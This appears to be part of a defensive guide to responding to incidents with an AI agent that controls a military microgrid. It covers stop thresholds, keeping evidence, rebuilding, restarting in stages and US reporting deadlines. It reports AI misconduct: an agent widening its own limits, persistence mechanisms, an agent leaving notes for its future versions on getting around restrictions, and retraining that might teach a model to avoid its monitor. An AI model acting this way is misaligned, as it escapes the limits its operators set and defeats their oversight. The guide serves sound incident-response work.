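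A rough calculation can help. Let p be the chance that an alert is real, H the harm that an automatic stop would prevent compared with waiting for the engineer, and C the cost of a mistaken stop. Stopping automatically is worthwhile when pH is greater than (1 − p)C, which means:

p > C / (C + H)

If a mistaken stop costs the base $500 in extra fuel and staff time, and a prompt one prevents $50,000 of damage, automatic shutdown makes sense for any alert with more than about a 1 per cent chance of being real. If the stop would cut power to a hospital ward, the harm from a mistaken stop (C) could be as large as the harm a prompt one prevents (H), and shutdown would make sense only if the alert were more likely than not to be real. Nobody can price these outcomes exactly, but the formula shows why a good fallback matters so much. It makes C small, so the operator can stop the agent on weaker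 evidence.

The formula treats each alert separately. A detector that raised 1,000 false alerts a day would keep the base on its schedule permanently, so only the most precise rules should trigger an automatic stop.

A sudden stop can also do damage. Saul warns that killing an agent can leave the systems that depend on it with corrupted data, and that returning to an older model can break other services. The microgrid's controller avoids one such problem by accepting all 12 set-points or none, so it can't act on an incomplete plan. Where stopping is riskier, the operator can reduce the agent's role in stages. *IR-4 Incident Handling* lists orderly degradation, a return to manual control and a full shutdown among the options.

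Through its CI Fortify programme, which began in May 2026, CISA asks infrastructure operators to work out the minimum they must keep running when they cut themselves off from the internet, telephones or suppliers. CISA and its partners published advice on isolation in July, and advice on recovery is still to come. MeriTalk's *CISA Preps CI Fortify Recovery Guidance, Urges Testing* quotes Matthew Rogers, one of the agency's industrial control experts, as warning that short tests of separate parts can give false confidence. At least one drill for the microgrid should therefore remove the agent, the vendor's support line and the public grid at the same time.

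### Stopping quickly without losing the evidence

The fastest way to stop a server is to pull out the plug, which also erases everything in its memory. Other ways of stopping the agent preserve far more:

| Action | What it ends | What may continue | Effect on evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn the panel switch | The agent's influence on the generators | The agent itself and its other connections | None |
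| Close the gateway | The sandbox's connections | Programs inside the sandbox | Very little |
| Pause the microVM | Everything inside it | Copied tokens, programs elsewhere | Keeps the memory intact |
| Kill the harness process | That process | Programs it started, the timer | Loses that process's memory |
| Cut the server's power | Everything on the server | Copied tokens, programs elsewhere | Loses all memory; may damage files |

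Staff should try the actions in the table in order, and use the last two only if the others fail. If somebody is in danger, safety comes first, even if evidence is lost. Staff should rarely face that choice, because the panel switch lets them protect the equipment without touching the server.

Evidence can also disappear while staff decide what to do. In Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone* (2026), Brandy Wityak of the security company LevelBlue explains that new log entries start to replace old ones immediately, and that every action on a machine may overwrite evidence in its memory. Several organisations have taken three days to tell her team that they couldn't find the logs she asked for, or had never kept them. She was discussing AI tools that employees use without permission, but server memory and logs can be overwritten in the same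 way.

The single-use microVM makes this problem worse. The host destroys each one within 60 seconds, so an alarm that takes two minutes comes after the memory is gone. The host could instead save each run's memory for an hour. If each microVM has 2 gigabytes of memory, the last 12 runs would take up 24 gigabytes. The saved memory may hold sensitive data, so it needs the same protection as the prompts.

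Staff should hash each saved file, store it where the agent's administrators can't change it, and examine only a copy. They should also record who did what and when; Nelson and colleagues accept a paper logbook for this. Refused tool calls are worth keeping because they show what the agent tried to do. Staff should also keep the model's weights as evidence, but nobody should run them outside a secure test. Mondaq reports that OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the pre-release model from the Hugging Face incident and restricted researchers' access to it.

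If staff use an AI model to help read the records, the October practices advise using one from a different family to cross-check the facts. A related model might share the original's blind spots. Some questions may still have no definite answer. According to Legal 500's *When The Model Becomes The Crime Scene* (2026), tampering with a model's training changes its outputs in small, statistical ways and leaves no clear log entry, and a vendor's contract may not oblige it to help investigators.

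Some organisations move an intruder to a sandbox and watch what it does. Nelson and colleagues warn that this delays containment, which can be dangerous, and that the legal department should discuss it first. An operator with live generators has little reason to take that risk, because staff can replay the saved records on a replica.

### Removing the ways back in and rebuilding

After saving the evidence, staff search every machine the agent's access could reach for every persistence mechanism in the inventory. Nelson and colleagues warn that a superficial search can let an incident continue elsewhere without anyone watching. Notes need particular care, because even a correctly rebuilt server would start with the same problem if it loaded a note about evading restrictions. One of OpenAI's agents had earlier left notes for future versions of itself about getting around the company's restrictions,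 according to a Reuters report cited by Mondaq.

Rebuilding from verified copies is safer than cleaning the old server, because nobody can be sure that a search found everything. Choosing the right copies is difficult. Last night's backup is useless if somebody altered the system three weeks ago, so staff should go back to a baseline from before the earliest sign of trouble and reapply only the changes they can explain. Nelson and colleagues recommend checking backups for signs of compromise, and note that a very sophisticated attack may require replacing the hardware.

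A rebuild doesn't fix a fault that was in the approved version. If the agent edited its settings without an instruction, restoring the same weights brings back whatever led it to do so. The operator then needs narrower permissions, a different model or a task that doesn't present the same conflict.

Retraining the model might reinforce the behaviour or make it harder to detect next time. For example, training that penalises a model only when a monitor catches it might teach the model to avoid the monitor. National Law Review reports that, for incidents during training, the agencies ask for recovery methods that avoid both risks. The base doesn't train its agent, but it can ask the vendor how any corrected version was made and tested.

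### Conditions for restarting

Before the restart, the team repeats the acceptance test, including the checks of the alarms, log, network allowlist, permissions and stop switch. Under the October practices, operators should also confirm that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it.

The microgrid team should first send the recorded requests to the rebuilt system, which should refuse the harmful ones every time. The team should then give the agent the same readings on the replica and let it choose its own actions. One clean run proves little, but by the rule of three, 300 clean runs would put an upper bound of about 1 per cent on the chance of a repeat.

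The agent can then return in stages. For the first week, it might only advise, and an engineer would enter any set-points by hand. Next, it could control the batteries within half their usual range, and later everything. The controller's limits stay in place throughout.

Somebody must then accept the remaining risk. The Vanguard USA reports that the agencies want operators to resume only if senior leaders are satisfied with that risk. For a US federal system, the authorising official should make that decision, not the vendor or the engineer who did the repair. The record should include what happened, what has changed, which tests the system passed, any conditions, the date of the next review and anything nobody could explain. An official may reasonably restart a system whose fault has no known cause if the fallback is good and the limits are tight, but should do so knowingly. The official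 can also leave the agent off, since the base can run without it.

### Who must be told, and how soon

Several US reporting duties already apply, whatever happens to the voluntary practices:

| Organisation | Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Federal civilian agency | Report the incident to CISA | 1 hour after its security team identifies it |
| Federal agency with a major incident | Tell Congress | 7 days |
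| Military base | Report through the armed forces' own cyber-defence chain | Depends on type and impact |
| Defence contractor with the standard cyber clause | Report to the department; keep images of affected systems for 90 days | 72 hours |
| Owner or operator in the bulk power system | Report to CISA and the industry's information-sharing centre | 1 hour after confirming a reportable incident; end of the next day for an attempt |
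| Pipeline or railway under a federal security directive | Report to CISA | 24 hours |
| Company listed on a US stock exchange | Tell investors about a material incident | 4 business days after deciding that it is material |

Operators should keep the contact details on paper and check the current text of these rules, because agencies revise them. A broader rule under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act would require many operators to report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. Tech Jacks Solutions describes these deadlines as proposed, so operators need to check whether the rule is now in force.

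Lawmakers wrote these reporting duties mostly with attacks in mind. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) classes malfunctions as "AI-induced incidents". The legal definition for federal agencies, as quoted by Nelson and colleagues, may cover both, because it includes a violation of "law, security policies, security procedures, or acceptable use policies". If the microgrid agent widened its own limits, it would break the base's security policy even without an intruder, so the base should probably report it. Other laws define incidents differently, and an operator's lawyers should compare the definitions before an incident triggers a reporting deadline.

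Mondaq's *When AI Becomes The Hacker* says it is unsettled who must give notice when an organisation's agent breaks into somebody else's system. The organisation should tell the victim straight away, because the victim may need to cancel credentials and save logs before they are lost. Contracts with the model's vendor can settle in advance who calls whom and which records each side must hand over.

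Lawyers may want to control what goes into the report. National Law Review points out that the October document doesn't address legal privilege, which can keep some investigation records out of court. It also notes that saving prompts and reasoning may conflict with privacy rules or deletion schedules. These are reasons to agree on a procedure beforehand, but a one-hour deadline would still apply.

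A near miss may not fall under any of these duties. If the microgrid agent tried to change its settings and the kernel blocked the change, NIST and NSA would probably learn of it only through a voluntary report. They ask that such reports describe what the agent did without permission and give the best available explanation of why, as well as list any compromised machines.
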